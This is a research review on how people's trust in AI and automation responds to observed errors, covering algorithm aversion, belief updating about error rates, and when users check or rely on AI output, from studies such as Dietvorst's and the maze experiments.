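Seeing the model's errors lowered participants' estimates of its accuracy and brought them closer to the truth. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to come within five percentiles 47% of the time, while those who had watched only the model expected 28%. The average bonus it would have earned implies a true figure of about 18%. Participants also overestimated their own accuracy. Those who had practised with feedback thought that 27% to 32% of their own forecasts came that close, when the true figure was about 14%.

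People who had seen both forecasters still rated the model slightly higher than themselves, at 37% against 32%, but across the studies people who had seen both usually made the mistake of betting on the human. Most of those who reported equal confidence in the two also bet on the human. It seems that people choose an algorithm only when they think it is clearly better, and that watching it make errors removes that belief.

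One reason may be that people expect human judgment to improve. Participants rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. If that were true, past errors would predict future errors better for a model than for a person. But in the second study, where all 206 participants got feedback while practising on 15 students, their average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles in practice to 28.6 in the paid round.

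These studies differ from everyday use of an AI agent in how often people see errors. In the student task, the model missed by about 23 percentiles on average, so participants saw some error in almost every forecast. A developer may see dozens of good results before a bad one. Dietvorst and colleagues also expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm whose errors they don't see, so aversion offers little protection against hidden errors.

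### The effect of slight control

People are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to forecast students' percentiles on a mathematics test. They told participants that a statistical model was available and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose to use it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

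How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. Even people with the 2-percentile limit used only about two-thirds of it. An adjustment that small can do little about an average error of 17.5 percentiles, so participants can't have valued it mainly as a way to correct mistakes. They earned more when they could adjust the forecasts, because more of them used the model.

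Participants in these two studies knew the model's average error but had not seen it make errors before they chose. A third study came closer to testing whether people use a model after seeing it err. More than 800 people made ten forecasts with the model and then learned how well they had done. Some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them. Dietvorst and colleagues found that those who could adjust the forecasts were more likely to choose the model again for the next round.

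In the pricing experiment by Normann and colleagues, more players likewise adopted the algorithm when they could override it. Control helped the forecasters because it made them more willing to use a model that was better than they were. It would presumably also make people more willing to use an AI that is worse than they are, and a small adjustment would protect them no better in that case.

### When people prefer algorithms

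Logg and colleagues reported six experiments in which people without special expertise followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The experiments on aversion, which seem to contradict this result, are consistent with it for people who have not yet seen an algorithm fail. In their 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues point out that most participants in their earlier studies chose the algorithm when they had no information about its performance. People tend to favour algorithms at first, and to favour them less after seeing them make errors.

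People may expect too much of an algorithm before they see it make errors. Participants in the airline study who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites inflated expectations as a possible reason why people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it err, along with doubts about whether it can learn from its mistakes. If inflated expectations do contribute, a supplier who oversells a tool can expect a larger drop in use after its first errors.

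People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. Logg's participants and those in the 2015 studies chose an algorithm over another person more readily than over themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose own forecasts the algorithm could replace. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), aversion is often stronger among experts in the field, who have more reason to rate their own judgment highly. The 2018 paper cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms when making clinical predictions.

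People also avoid algorithms for reasons that have little to do with errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists several from earlier research, including tasks that seem subjective or emotional, ethical worries about high-risk decisions, and algorithms whose workings people can't follow. People may also override an algorithm to protect their reputation. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) built an economic model in which following or overriding an algorithm reveals something about a worker's ability. Less skilled workers in the model would forecast more accurately by following the algorithm, but they sometimes override it to avoid looking unskilled. This is rational for them even if they know exactly how accurate the algorithm is.

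The evidence is stronger for some of these influences than for others. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned whether people saw an algorithm perform and whether they had control over it, so they could isolate the effect of each. The comparison between experts and lay people is harder to interpret because the two groups differ in many ways besides expertise. Weitzner presents a theoretical model without an experiment to support it.

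### Delegation and advice in the same players

Most experiments measure either delegation or the acceptance of advice, so differences between the two may come from different participants or tasks. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured both in the same people. They ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. The AIs' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Players knew the AIs only by nicknames, so they had to judge them by their play.

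In one part of each game, the moderator read out a question clue by clue, and any human or AI player could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned ten points. A wrong interruption lost the team five points and barred the whole team from the question. Before any question, a team could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game. Leaving an AI unmuted was a form of delegation, because it could answer for the team before anyone reviewed its answer.

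The other part tested whether teams accepted advice from the AIs. The team agreed on an answer, saw its two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Muted AIs still took part, so a team could value an AI's knowledge while distrusting its judgment about when to speak.

An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted AIs up to 30% more on topics where the AIs did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and they achieved 79% of the gain possible for a player who knew every question and AI answer in advance. Both figures are estimates, because nobody knows whether a human teammate would have answered correctly if a muted AI had been active or an active AI had been muted.

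Teams did less well on timing. Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. Late muting is hard to count as a mistake, since a team has to see some wrong answers before it has a reason to mute. The early decisions look more like aversion. They came almost ten questions too soon on average, in games of 20 questions, and a muted AI had no chance to regain its place.

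When the same players weighed advice, they did very well. Their own first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. When they were wrong and an AI offered the correct answer, they failed to take it in 3.9% of cases. When they were right and at least one AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 1.7%. (Gor and colleagues give slightly lower figures, 3.7% and 1.5%, in the published conference version.)

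Track record played a much smaller part in these decisions. One of the researchers watched recordings of the teams' discussions and noted why they changed their answers when the candidates conflicted. In 55% of cases the team adopted an answer that both AIs had given, and in about a third it relied on its own knowledge. An AI's reputation was the reason in only about 2%. That makes sense, because a team has to rely mostly on past performance before an AI answers, but can judge the answer itself afterwards. The difference may be exaggerated, though, because teams had already used reputation to choose their AIs and may not have said aloud everything that influenced them.

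An AI's agreement with the team was a useful sign but could also mislead. In 31 cases, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other gave the correct one, and the team kept its wrong answer in 20 of those cases. Confidence also made players harder to help. Teams that were confident in a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct AI answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams.

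### Abandonment and return

Self-confidence was also central to studies that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could operate parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The researchers introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee (1992) describes four such experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each participant's bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much participants used the three automatic controllers.

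Operators tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves and to take over when they didn't, so the same fault can affect people differently. Lee and See describe a study of a navigation aid for drivers, in which errors reduced trust and use more in a city the drivers knew than in one they didn't. Likewise, a developer may stop using an agent after one bad edit to a program she knows well, but keep using it in a programming language she can barely read, where she would also be less able to spot its errors.

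Trust dropped most immediately after a fault occurred, with smaller effects over several trials. It recovered gradually after a temporary fault, but with a permanent fault it kept falling until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. A fault's predictability mattered as much as its size, and a small fault with erratic effects could damage trust more than a large, constant one.

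Lee and See describe trust as changing exponentially, closing a fixed share of the remaining gap in each period. Suppose a fault lowers an operator's trust by 10 points, and each trouble-free trial restores a third of the remaining shortfall. The shortfall is then 6.7 points after one trial, 4.4 after two, 3.0 after three and just under 2 after four. If the operator's confidence in her own control was 5 points below her original trust in the machine, she should return to the automation after two good trials, or after four if the difference was only 2 points.

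This calculation assumes that she sees the trouble-free trials. An operator who has switched to manual control can't watch the automatic controller succeed, and Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust often doesn't fully recover when the automation improves. Two operators with nearly the same initial trust can end up trusting the machine very differently, because only the one who keeps using it sees it work. Some operators avoid this by using automation they distrust for a while to find out how it behaves, even though their performance suffers somewhat. Users of AI agents have a stronger reason to do so, since suppliers often replace the underlying model, and the new version may no longer make the errors that led a developer to give up on the agent.

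Early failures have the most lasting effect on trust and use. In research that Lee and See review, people who started with unreliable automation continued to trust and use it less after it improved, whereas trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. Distrust could also be specific, as when a fault in one of the plant's controllers did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, however, participants carried their expectations of an AI from one task to the next. The difference makes sense because the plant's operators dealt with separate machines, while a user of a general-purpose agent deals with the same system in every task.

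Another plant experiment casts some doubt on the idea that people are simply less forgiving of machines. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let participants hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust dropped quickly when performance declined, whichever partner people thought they had. But the decision to delegate depended more strongly on trust when the partner was a machine. One explanation is that participants felt solely responsible for the result when they worked with a machine, but felt they shared responsibility with a human partner.

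High trust can also sustain itself. Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted, did the task by hand when they distrusted it, and monitored the automation less the more they trusted it. Lee and See point out that trust may therefore keep growing despite occasional faults, because an operator who rarely checks the automation sees few of them.

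## Do people respond to the real error rate or to the one they believe in?

People mostly respond to the error rate they believe in. The real rate affects their choices mainly by changing that belief, often slowly. The most direct evidence comes from the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, who scripted a simulated assistant to be wrong 70% of the time on grammar, 40% on travel planning and 10% on questions about images. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, in varying order, for a total of 7,200 rounds across all participants. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's, and said how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

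Participants were more likely to delegate when they believed before a round that the assistant was more accurate, and less likely when they were more confident in their own ability. The researchers estimate that someone with a 50% chance of delegating would delegate about 59% of the time if she thought the assistant 20 percentage points more accurate, and about 42% of the time if she were instead 20 points more confident in herself. Participants tended to choose whichever they rated higher, the assistant or themselves, but not always. Someone who cared only about getting the answer right would have chosen it every time.

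The assistant's error rate was always the same on a given task, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the error rate from that of the task. Participants delegated travel and image questions more often than grammar questions even when they reported the same belief about the assistant's accuracy. They may have sensed the real error rate in a way their reports didn't capture, or they may have preferred to judge grammar for themselves.

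### Half as far as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how far new evidence should move a belief. For an error rate, it comes down to counting, if a person treats her starting belief as a number of imagined past cases:

believed error rate = (imagined errors + errors seen) ÷ (imagined cases + cases seen)

Suppose a user believes the assistant is wrong 25% of the time, as firmly as if she had watched it do four tasks and fail at one. If it then makes an error, she should count two errors in five tasks and raise her estimate by 15 points, to 40%. Biswas and colleagues found that participants' revisions were only about 52% as large as this rule prescribes. With a revision of that size, she would raise her estimate by about 8 points, to 33%.

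The shortfall adds up over ten rounds. The table shows where this user would end up on each of the three tasks if each of her revisions were 52% as large as the rule calls for.

| Real error rate | Errors seen in ten rounds | Belief under Bayes' rule | Belief of the slower reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 14% | 19% |
| 40% | 4 | 36% | 31% |
| 70% | 7 | 57% | 42% |

If the real error rates were 60 points apart, her beliefs would end up only about 22 points apart, even though she saw the correct answer every time. This does little harm if her starting belief was close to the truth, but if it was far off, she may keep making the wrong choice for many tasks.

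The figure of 52% is probably a little too low. To measure how firmly participants held their starting beliefs, the researchers asked what they would believe if the assistant's next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. Many replies made no sense as probabilities, so the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 revisions. Looser criteria gave similar figures, between 47% and 49%. But careless replies to hypothetical questions add noise to the benchmark, which makes people seem slower to revise their beliefs than they are.

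### Beliefs from before the first task

Before they had seen the assistant do anything, participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation expected it to be about 8 points more accurate. Participants who knew more about AI also expected higher accuracy.

Participants' expectations carried over from one task to the next, but less than the link between their beliefs on successive tasks suggests. Part of that link exists only because some people are optimistic about AI throughout. The assistant's real accuracy on the previous task gives a better test, because it depended on the order in which participants happened to do the tasks. People who had just seen the assistant get 90% right began the next task only about 5 points more optimistic than people who had just seen it get 30% right.

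The same analysis shows that the real error rate affected participants' expectations only as far as they had noticed it. Once Biswas and colleagues accounted for what participants believed at the end of a task, the assistant's actual accuracy on that task no longer helped predict their expectations for the next one.

### Judging an AI by what people find hard

People also misread the errors they do see. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume an AI will struggle with whatever people struggle with, which they call human projection. They gave an August 2023 version of ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, and it failed about as often on problems most people solve as on problems most people get wrong.

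The researchers then paid participants to predict performance on these problems. One group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and another of 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. For each 10-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of a person's chance of success by 6.5 points and ChatGPT's by 3.2 points. Human difficulty therefore affected their predictions for ChatGPT about half as much as their predictions for people, when it should have had almost no effect on the ChatGPT predictions.

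Projection also changes what people infer from a single error. Suppose a strong student fails 1% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, a weak student fails 20% and 80%, and a given student is equally likely to be either. If he fails a hard problem, the chance that he is weak rises from 50% to 62%. If he fails an easy one, it rises to 95%. Participants applied this reasoning, which is sound for students, to ChatGPT. They lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. But ChatGPT's failures on easy problems were no more informative than its failures on hard ones about how it would do on the rest.

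The same habit can make people use an AI too much. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, and learned each time whether their pick had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers as a chatbot does, 34% of participants gave it all 20 problems, and only 55% chose the best plan. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 15% gave it all 20 and 73% chose the best plan. Seeing the AI do better on hard problems apparently persuaded some participants that it must be better at easy ones too, despite 30 rounds of evidence about each kind. This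 mistake lowered their score by only about 1.2 correct answers in 20, on average.

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested the idea on a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real exchanges in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. The answers were all equally useless, but some errors were understandable and others were bizarre. For example, if a parent asked which car seat to buy, an understandable error would be to explain where in the car to install one, and a bizarre error would be to recommend a brand of baby food. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. Of those who had seen the understandable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the bizarre ones. Few participants went on to use the chatbot, about 15 in one group and 6 in the other, so the evidence on stated interest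 is much stronger than the evidence on use.

The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues seems to contradict these results, since errors on simple diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones. But participants' general expectations of AI did fall more after errors on simple diagrams, so the type of diagram may have affected their beliefs without measurably affecting their bids. Bids also responded only weakly to errors, falling by about 1.5 cents with each additional one. Even if one error on a simple diagram had lowered bids as much as two on complex diagrams, the experiment could easily have missed the difference when participants saw only one error.

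The two experiments also gave people different evidence. In the mathematics experiment, participants saw one result before revising their predictions, so they had to guess what it implied. In the diagram experiment, participants saw ten results and then a summary with the percentage of errors, so they had less to guess. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. If so, showing users a tally of results could reduce the effect of a single odd failure.

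### Errors on an unrelated task

A user who knows exactly how well an AI does one task may still hold its errors on another task against it. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to play farmers predicting how much water two invented crops needed. Participants received a simple rule for making fairly good predictions about one crop, but had to work out the relationship for the other themselves. They studied 20 past AI predictions for each crop, practised for ten rounds with feedback, and then made ten paid predictions. After each paid prediction, they could replace their own figure with the AI's, but they couldn't see the AI's figure before deciding.

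For some participants, the AI predicted both crops as well as anyone could. For others, it predicted the easy crop just as well but made large systematic errors on the hard one. Those errors affected what people did with the easy crop, even though they should not have.

| How the unpredictable part of water demand varied | Easy crop delegated when the AI was good at both | Easy crop delegated when the AI was bad at the hard crop |
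|---|---|---|
| Small variations every time | 46% | 35% |
| Large variations now and then | 52% | 41% |

Even the higher delegation rates were too low. In the first condition, participants' own predictions for the easy crop were off by an average of 7.8 units, compared with 2.5 for the AI's predictions, and each unit of error reduced the payment.

Beliefs about accuracy alone don't easily explain the drop from 52% to 41%. In that condition, the two groups' estimates of how well the AI predicted the easy crop didn't differ significantly. But participants found the AI less reliable and less trustworthy in general when it was bad at the hard crop. That general impression seems to have influenced their choice about the easy crop, even though they had better information for that choice.

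Errors on the easy crop had no such consistent effect on delegation of the hard one. When water demand varied a little every time, delegation of the hard crop fell from 78% to 73%, which could be chance. When it varied a lot but only occasionally, delegation rose from 71% to 82%, which Erlei and colleagues had not expected. Participants who clearly saw what the AI was bad at may have found it easier to see what it was good at, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

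Delegation also depended on how well people knew their own error rate. When the AI made systematic errors on the easy crop, participants who predicted better than the AI delegated only 10% to 20% of their predictions, while those who predicted worse still delegated around 55%. On the hard crop, systematic errors reduced delegation among good and bad forecasters alike, apparently because participants without a rule to follow couldn't tell whether they were better or worse than the AI.

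### Trusting the AI overall, misjudging it case by case

A user can have a reasonable idea of how accurate an AI is overall and still give it the wrong weight in a particular case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists who diagnosed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The radiologists first learned how the AI had performed against other doctors and saw 50 examples of its output. Only 16% of those who answered the final survey thought the AI was inaccurate. With a panel of five specialists as the standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the experiment. The radiologists always made the diagnosis themselves, so the study is about reliance on advice rather than delegation.

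Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' assessments about 18% closer to those predictions, but did not make their diagnoses more accurate on average. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with what they have seen for themselves. An ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists behaved as if they gave their own information a weight of 0.87 and the AI's 0.26.

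Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a condition, or odds of one to four. The AI then gives a reading that is nine times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the reading rests on separate evidence, she should multiply her odds by nine, which gives nine to four, or a 69% chance. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, leaving out a constant in their model, she arrives at only 35%.

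Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make a radiologist's diagnosis worse, because she still moves in the right direction. But the radiologists also treated the AI's reading as separate evidence, which it usually wasn't, because both had looked at the same X-ray. If the AI reacted to a shadow that a radiologist had already taken into account, its reading added little new information, and she should hardly have changed her assessment. Radiologists who counted the same shadow twice could move in the wrong direction.

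As a result, diagnoses improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when its predictions were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, as long as radiologists keep making these mistakes, most cases are best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. For this kind of work, a user needs to know when the AI's errors are likely and how far its evidence overlaps with her own, as well as its overall error rate.

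### Stated error rates

Suppliers could try to correct users' beliefs by telling them how often an AI is wrong. In 2019, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach reported that people's trust in a machine learning model depended on both the accuracy they were told and the accuracy they then observed. The observed accuracy could also change how much the stated accuracy affected their trust.

A stated error rate that is accurate for the supplier's tests may also not hold for the user's work. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) recreated this problem in an experiment with 330 people. Over 30 rounds, participants judged whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. In each round they could answer themselves or pick one of ten AI systems to answer for them, and afterwards they learned whether the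 answer was right. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were low quality. The researchers didn't tell participants how many, and replaced the systems after every round so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was about 90% for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. Those bad systems did well in tests but failed in use because they had been trained on poor data. A final group of 30 people, who faced nine bad systems, also saw the quality of the training data, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

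In the researchers' calculations, good systems are right 90% of the time, bad ones 15%, and people working alone about 55%. The table applies these figures to someone who picks a system at random and to someone who picks one with a high score. The last column gives the share of decisions that participants delegated, combining those who saw scores with those who saw only names.

| Bad systems among ten | Real error rate of a random pick | Real error rate of a pick with a high score | Decisions delegated |
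|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.5% | 19% | 60% |
| 6 | 55% | 35% | 48% |
| 9 | 77.5% | 66% | 33% |

The same stated error rate of 10% thus corresponded to a real one of 19%, 35% or 66%, depending on the number of bad systems. People working alone would be wrong about 45% of the time, so a typical participant should always have delegated when there were three bad systems, but when there were nine, only if she could identify the good one. Participants adjusted in the right direction, but much too little. Their beliefs help to explain why. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and these estimates barely improved over the rounds.

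The accuracy scores had no significant effect on how often people delegated, but they did help people choose better systems. In each block of ten decisions, participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right when there were three bad systems, and about 0.8 more when there were six. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. An imperfect accuracy score can therefore help people choose between AIs even if it does little to help them decide whether to use one at all.

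Even participants who had full information, and could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI. The researchers asked participants how many systems were bad, but not how often they expected the good one to be right, so we can't tell whether participants doubted what they had been told or believed it and preferred to decide for themselves.

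### When users get less feedback

Participants in the market experiment and in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues learned after every round whether the answer was right, but their beliefs still lagged well behind the real error rates. People who use an AI for real work rarely get such complete feedback, and errors they never notice can't change their beliefs.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example notices 15% of her agent's errors and assumes everything else is correct. If the agent's real error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the rate she observes rises from 1.5% to 3%. With the costs assumed earlier, checking is her best choice at both real rates, but she would decide against it at both observed rates, even if she revised her beliefs perfectly from the errors she noticed.

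## What makes people check an AI's work, and what makes them stop?

A user who underestimates an AI's error rate has too little reason to check its work, but even a user who knows the rate must decide whether checking is worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that overreliance is often a choice. Their paper introduced the cost-benefit account of overreliance on AI, drawing on behavioural economists' work on how people ration mental effort. Many other researchers have explained the failure to check as a flaw in thinking, such as anchoring on the first answer or trusting a machine more because it gives reasons.

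In this account, a user can solve a task herself, verify the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Solving or verifying takes effort but makes her more likely to be right. She weighs the effort against that benefit, not always consciously, and accepts the answer when the effort doesn't seem worth it. The time-based formulas use the same comparison but count minutes, whereas this account uses effort and reward as the user feels them.

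The account offered a reason why, in most experiments, an AI's explanations left overreliance unchanged or increased it, when designers had hoped they would help people catch its mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues noticed that in those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Judging the list is about as hard as judging the meal. Checking an explanation saves no effort if it takes as much work as doing the task, so explanations should reduce overreliance only where the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

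### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to pick the true exit of each maze from four possible ones. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall. Everyone practised with feedback and then worked without it. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

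The first study had 340 participants. The second compared the 170 of them who had seen highlighted routes with 170 new people, who got the route as a list of written directions. In the fourth, each of 114 people worked at two pay rates, $0.01 and $0.50 per correct maze.

| Comparison | People compared | Change in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, no explanation | 85 | +3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
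| Highlighted route instead of none, easy maze | 170 | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) |
| Highlighted route instead of none, medium maze | 170 | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) |
| Highlighted route instead of none, hard maze | 170 | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) |
| Highlighted route instead of written one, medium maze | 170 | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) |
| Highlighted route instead of written one, hard maze | 170 | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) |
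| Bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01, hard maze | 114 | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) |

These are estimates from a statistical model, not percentages. They look like log-odds, because a comparison with a group that never accepted a wrong suggestion produced an estimate of about 40. If they are, then for someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion on a hard maze, seeing the highlighted route would lower that chance to about 15%. Raising the bonus from one cent to fifty instead would lower it to about 28%.

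Harder mazes made people accept far more wrong suggestions. The highlighted route clearly helped on hard mazes but made no measurable difference on easy ones, where finding the exit was little more work than following the route. The researchers had also expected it to help on medium mazes, but the effect there was too small to distinguish from chance. Written directions, which people had to trace through the maze step by step, worked no better than no explanation.

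The third study tested whether some overreliance would remain even if the errors were obvious. For 15 people, the highlighted route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. People evidently don't accept an answer they can see is wrong, although with so few people and only a few wrong suggestions each, the true rate of accepting them could be somewhat above zero.

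The last study measured how much 76 people would pay to make checking easier. They chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The computer adjusted the lower payment towards the point where they had no preference. They gave up about 19 more credits for explanations that highlighted the route than for written ones. This difference was worth just under two cents, in a task where a correct answer earned at most ten cents.

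The effect of the bonus also fits a rough calculation. The AI was wrong about one time in five, so a perfect check was worth about 0.2 cents when the bonus was one cent and 10 cents when it was fifty. At the usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants earn those amounts in 0.6 seconds and 30 seconds. Someone who cared only about money should never have checked for the one-cent bonus, but might have for the fifty-cent one. In the first three studies, correct answers earned nothing extra, so those who checked must have wanted to be right or enjoyed the puzzles, as a few said they did.

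Mazes make it easy to check an AI's explanation, because a route through a wall proves the AI wrong, whereas many real explanations give only a rough idea of how an AI reached its answer. These studies show that people respond to the effort and reward of checking, but they can't show whether people check less when errors become rarer, because the AI's error rate stayed about the same throughout.

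### Scepticism, checking and reliance

The maze studies inferred checking from people's answers, so a participant who traced the route but overlooked the wall counted the same as one who never looked. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, find the same gap across research on people who use generative AI for tasks. They separate three things that researchers often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Checking, which they call verification, is comparing the answer with another source, and it can fail to reveal the error. Reliance, as before, is acting on the answer.

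Suppose an airline's chatbot gives a traveller the wrong baggage allowance. She may doubt the figure but use it anyway because the official rules are hard to find. She may look up the rules, misread them and accept the wrong figure. Or she may distrust chatbots and ignore the figure without checking it. Someone who measures only reliance can't tell the first two cases apart, and would count the third as a success. All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism.

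The review's findings mostly support the idea that people check more when checking is easier. For example, Kim and colleagues found that people answering factual questions with an AI's help relied less on its wrong answers when it cited sources. Blanchard and colleagues attribute this to sources making answers easier to check, since a user can follow a link instead of starting her own search.

In the same line of research, by contrast, explanations without sources led people to rate the answers more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The cost-benefit account doesn't easily explain this. An explanation that is too much trouble to check should make no difference, just as the written directions made none in the maze studies. If people accept more wrong answers after reading an explanation, it has probably convinced them that the answer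 is more likely to be right. One could keep the account by saying that the explanation lowered the error rate they believed the AI had. Their choice to rely on it would then be reasonable given that belief, but the explanation gave them no good reason to hold it.

General warnings have weak and mixed effects. Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the students took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who saw no notice. Spearing and colleagues found that a measure drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims. A general warning doesn't make checking easier, and it applies equally to every answer. In the worked example, the developer should start checking at an error rate of 4.6%, so a notice that raised her estimate of the error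 rate from 2% to 3% would give her no reason to start.

More specific information looks more promising. When Cabrera and colleagues told users what kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong, users in three domains became better at finding its errors. It isn't clear whether people check more on their own when the subject is risky. Blanchard and colleagues point out that studies have usually covered only one subject, such as medicine, without a less risky one for comparison.

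### When users can't judge the work

A source or a highlighted route helps only users who know what to look for. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company work on an assignment the company uses to hire data scientists. The group included five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. They all used the same coding agent for 30 minutes while thinking aloud.

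Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. As stated in the instructions, the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. Without intervention, the agent built a circular one. For example, it might count an employee as leaving if she works long hours and attends few meetings, and then train a model to predict leaving from hours and meetings. The model would look very accurate because its inputs already define the outcome, but the company would learn nothing about who will leave.

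Ma and colleagues rated how much of the decision-making each participant kept. Those who kept more finished less of the assignment (a rank correlation of −0.59) but could explain the result much better afterwards (+0.73). Those who delegated more also produced invalid solutions more often, though this evidence is weaker. Participants whose way of working led mainly to a finished product averaged 52% of the available validity points, compared with 62% for those whose way of working led mainly to understanding. The researchers tested a similar gap between participants who understood their solution well and those who didn't, and it could have been due to chance.

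Eight participants counted as experts and 12 as novices, based on how they described their own skills. Experts more often explored the data first, split the work into steps and told the agent which methods to use. Novices more often pasted in the whole assignment and skimmed what came back. Four participants criticised the substance of the agent's work and steered it accordingly, and all four were experts. Experts scored 51% on questions about their own solutions and novices scored 22%, but the novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete.

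Experts weren't always careful, however. One gave the whole job to three subagents, copies of the agent that each work on part of it, and ran out of time before he could review the result. Fifteen participants ended up with a trained model, and 11 of these models were circular. None of those 11 participants noticed, although four were experts.

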